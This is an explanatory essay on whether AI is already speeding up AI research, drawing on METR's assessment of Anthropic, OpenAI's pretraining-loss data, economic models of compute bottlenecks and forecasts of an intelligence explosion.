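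Suppose a researcher suspects a model would learn more if difficult scientific texts came late in its training, after simpler ones. She first has to decide that this question deserves her time more than dozens of others. Then she writes code that reorders the training data, trains some small models with and without the change, and compares how well they predict unseen text. If the change seems to help, someone has to decide whether to use it in the next large model.

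| Step | How well can a program check it? | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Poorly, because its value may take months to show | Judgement |
| Write the code | Well, by running and timing it | Reasoning |
| Run small experiments | Well, by measuring the small models | Computing power |
| Read the results | Partly, because luck can look like success | Judgement and repeated runs |
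| Decide what to scale up | Only by training the large model | Judgement and a great deal of computing power |

AI already does most of the coding. Interpreting the results is harder than it looks, because two models trained in the same way from different random starting points will get slightly different scores. Researchers can calculate how many training runs they need with the formula for the size of a drug trial, using runs in place of patients. If luck typically moves a model's score by 0.5% and the new order of texts improves it by 0.25%, they need about 64 runs with the change and 64 without. An agent could plan those runs in seconds but would still need the chips to carry them out.

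Small experiments can also mislead. A trick that helps a small model may do nothing for one a thousand times larger, or even harm it. An experienced researcher has a sense of which results will carry over to larger models, so she needs fewer expensive tests than a beginner.

In this field, then, Wang's third obstacle, experimentation, is largely a shortage of computing power.

### Is AI research a better fit for AI than mathematics?

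Patel makes the best case for Wang's comparison. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so one new concept may be worth more to them than a thousand settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they will use a trick nobody understands. The philosopher Toby Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or discover new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Problem through persistence, without those abilities, and that the same persistence would be worth much more in AI research.

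His example is the transformer, the design published in 2017 that today's language models are built on. Many researchers already knew about its main component, attention. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, and models are extremely good at combining ideas from neighbouring areas.

That combination looks easier in hindsight than it was. In 2015 it was one of countless possible designs, and nobody could have picked it out without training models to compare the designs. An AI that proposed the transformer along with 10,000 other designs would have needed enough computing power to find the good one.

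### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is already speeding up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company between August and October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

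METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks, such as making a program faster without changing its results, have a clear goal and test of success. METR would not be surprised if the speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

The public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index of general ability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than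 its competitors' are.

The result also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone would fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress continuing at the old pace before and after it. The internal models rule out that explanation.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the pace first rose. It found that AI on its own cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, most of the speed-up comes from people working much faster with AI's help.

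Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions cover important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods are improving, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

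The company's reason is believable, but the missing details about bottlenecks would help most in judging Wang's claim. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check this finding themselves.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should know how much AI research is done by AI. Patel cites Anthropic's count that Claude "leads" more than 26% of this work at the company as of August, up from under 1% in February. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's data that AI research will be almost fully automated, plausibly by the end of 2027.

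Such a forecast depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which many new technologies follow, would pass 90% as early as February 2027. Both forecasts assume that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than the first, and METR's finding about the most important parts of training is a reason to doubt this.

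### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. To meet it, Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automated research must be a plausible cause. Faster growth in computing would not count.

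In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It put the figure just below two and considered a higher one plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

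In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had done so. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The announcement is therefore largely a forecast. It makes sense for the policy to count expected acceleration, since a warning issued only afterward would be much less useful. But the filing adds little independent evidence that AI has already doubled the pace of research. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, believes METR's measurements show that it has.

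### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of perplexity is a different kind of evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports it as pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures help competitors but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss normally takes a larger increase in computing.

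Automated research could produce such a break, but so could ordinary catching up, since a return to the usual pace after a long stall can look like a huge acceleration. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. On this account, when OpenAI solved its problems early this year, it could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power for which it had lacked a working method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

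The measurements may have faults too. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. That change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could distort the earlier trend but could not by itself cause a break in 2026. OpenAI also tests its models on a small sample of text, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same results plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, and a larger run is not evidence that AI has become a better researcher.

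A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that models improve seven times as fast. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. That is a prediction, and the fall in loss doesn't measure how much AI has contributed so far.

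### Can more thinking replace computing power?

If AI supplied a laboratory with the equivalent of a million researchers, they would still have to share its chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula from economics to examine how much this would hold them back. It combines research computing *K* and research labour *L* into a total amount of research *F*:

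*F* = (γ*K*ʳ + (1 − γ)*L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight given to computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are more like a bakery's gas and electric ovens, which can replace each other. When σ is below 1, they are more like ovens and flour, since a bakery with only one oven will not produce more bread if it gets a thousand extra sacks of flour.

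Suppose labour and computing have equal weight and the amount of computing stays fixed. The formula then gives these results:

| σ | Research with 100 times the labour | Research with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much | 330 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | 32 times as much |
| 0.5 | Just under twice as much | Just under twice as much |
| 0 | No more than before | No more than before |

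If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double the amount of research. If σ is 2.58, a shortage of computing power would do little to prevent very fast AI self-improvement.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This suggests that they could replace some labour with computing.

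The second estimate counts experiments near the size of the company's best model, on the theory that small tests are not enough. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. If a calculation costs a tenth as much but an experiment needs a thousand times as many, the experiment costs 100 times as much. The companies still spent a smaller share of their money on wages, as would be expected if more thinking could not replace those experiments. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

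So the same companies' behaviour suggests that labour and computing replace each other either easily or hardly at all, depending on whether researchers need large experiments. The data are too weak to settle which is right, because there are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had the ratio of research computing to training computing only for OpenAI in 2024, so they assumed it was one third for every company in every year. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong.

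A laboratory that can trust tests at a thousandth of full size can run a thousand of them with the computing power needed for one full-size experiment. Whitfill and Wu's results hold if AI is no better than people at predicting which small results will carry over to larger scales. If AI became much better at this, the same chips would support more useful experiments, and intelligence would again make up for part of the shortage of computing power, which Wang lists separately.

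Chips have more than one use, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes the computing needed for experiments, for running AI researchers and for training the finished model, and any of the three could run short. Human labour could also become the bottleneck if AI can do only some of the work. In the model presented in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a cheaper AI does more of the tasks it can already do, while a more capable one reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If an AI could not choose good research questions, for example, people would still have to choose them, however many copies of it were running.

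### Better researchers or more experiments?

METR's assessment is a clue about σ. If thinking could not replace experiments at all, AI could not have doubled Anthropic's progress just by making researchers faster, so either thinking replaced some experiments or Anthropic ran many more of them.

Cotra attributes most of the speedup to AI's help to researchers. The part of progress that comes from training with more computing did not speed up, so better methods must be arriving two to three times as fast. She assumes that research labour and experiments matter equally and that σ is 1. Discoveries therefore increase with the square root of labour, so the company needs four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten times because researchers find the easiest improvements first. Anthropic's employees informally report about twelve times.

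Faster coding alone could hardly explain such a figure. One participant in a discussion of a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, points out that if coding took half of people's time and nothing else got faster, total output could at most double. AI would also have to speed up planning experiments and reading results. The employees may simply be overestimating how much AI helps them, as the programmers in METR's first study did.

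Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives more of the credit to computing. He uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, in which

progress = labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research computing⁰·⁴⁵.

If AI makes researchers four times as productive, the company has four times as many ideas to test and a strong reason to give researchers four times as much computing. If it does, progress becomes four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and computing a factor of 1.9. If AI's help and the extra computing together caused the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI, AI's help alone would account for about 44% of the acceleration.

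METR's finding about training is consistent with this, since a company can use more chips for experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. But Tadepalli's calculation holds only if extra chips are easy to get. A company that had to take them from paying customers would probably add fewer, and AI would then account for a larger share of any remaining acceleration.

Tadepalli concludes that governments should favour rules that limit computing for research. Meta's proposal to reserve most computing for customers, which Wang cites, depends on much the same idea. The proposal would slow self-improvement much less if brilliant AI researchers needed very few experiments, although it would still leave fewer chips for running the AI researchers themselves.

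### Would each improvement speed up the next?

A company could automate all its research without causing an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu describe the rate at which training methods improve as

θ × *A*ᵠ × *F*ᵏ,

where *A* is the quality of the methods so far and *F* is the amount of research. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent φ reflects whether earlier progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and *k* is lower when many researchers duplicate each other's work.

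Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the methods further. If these researchers can easily replace experiments, an explosion requires φ + *k* > 1. If the sum is 1.2, each doubling of quality takes about 13% less time than the last. If the first doubling took a year, any number of doublings would fit into eight years, so something outside the formula would have to stop the process. If the sum is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, and progress continues without an explosion.

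Whitfill and Wu cite work by the researcher Ege Erdil and colleagues that finds that a sum above 1 is possible, though the evidence is mixed. If computing is a bottleneck, with σ below 1, an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human research alone could then have caused one.

The novelist and technologist Ramez Naam raised a related objection in 2014. He argued that if each gain in intelligence is much harder to achieve than the last, AI's self-improvement will slow down. In the formula, he expects φ to be low.

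### When do people expect AI research to be automated?

Recent forecasts differ widely, even among people who follow the field closely. Erdil gave his in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November.

| Who | Expectation |
|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months; superintelligence by 2030 |
| Lambert | Automated research on the design of models and the choice of training data within two to three years, but no dramatic change in the kind of model it produces |
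| Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029; a median of 2040 for full automation |
| Naam | Self-improvement that slows down as further gains become harder |
| Smith | An intelligence explosion that may matter less than many people in AI assume |

Some of these positions are closer than they look. Patel uses "superintelligence" to mean AI at least as good as the best experts in every field, which is a lower standard than greatly surpassing them. AI could reach that standard years before anyone automates all the work, so Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different events. Erdil is more cautious than Patel, but a 20% chance within little more than two years is still a serious warning.

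Smith's doubt is about what happens after an explosion, so it is compatible with Patel's forecast of what AI will be able to do.

Cautious forecasts of AI's speed have a poor recent record. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt, who studies this question closely, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well below METR's estimate. At the other extreme, Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, what she herself calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This requires σ and φ to be high enough for the acceleration to continue.

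Patel and Lambert disagree about what automated research would discover. Lambert expects agents to make models much cheaper to train and run. Companies have already cut the cost of serving a model by 10 to 30% after launch, and he thinks agents could bring efficiency close to the limits of the chips within a few years. He doubts that this will fundamentally change the models. Patel expects automated research to supply abilities that models still lack, including learning on the job. He can point to the transformer, which combined mostly familiar ideas and changed the field. Lambert will have been right if agents spend the next three years making today's models a hundred times cheaper and those models still retain nothing between sessions.
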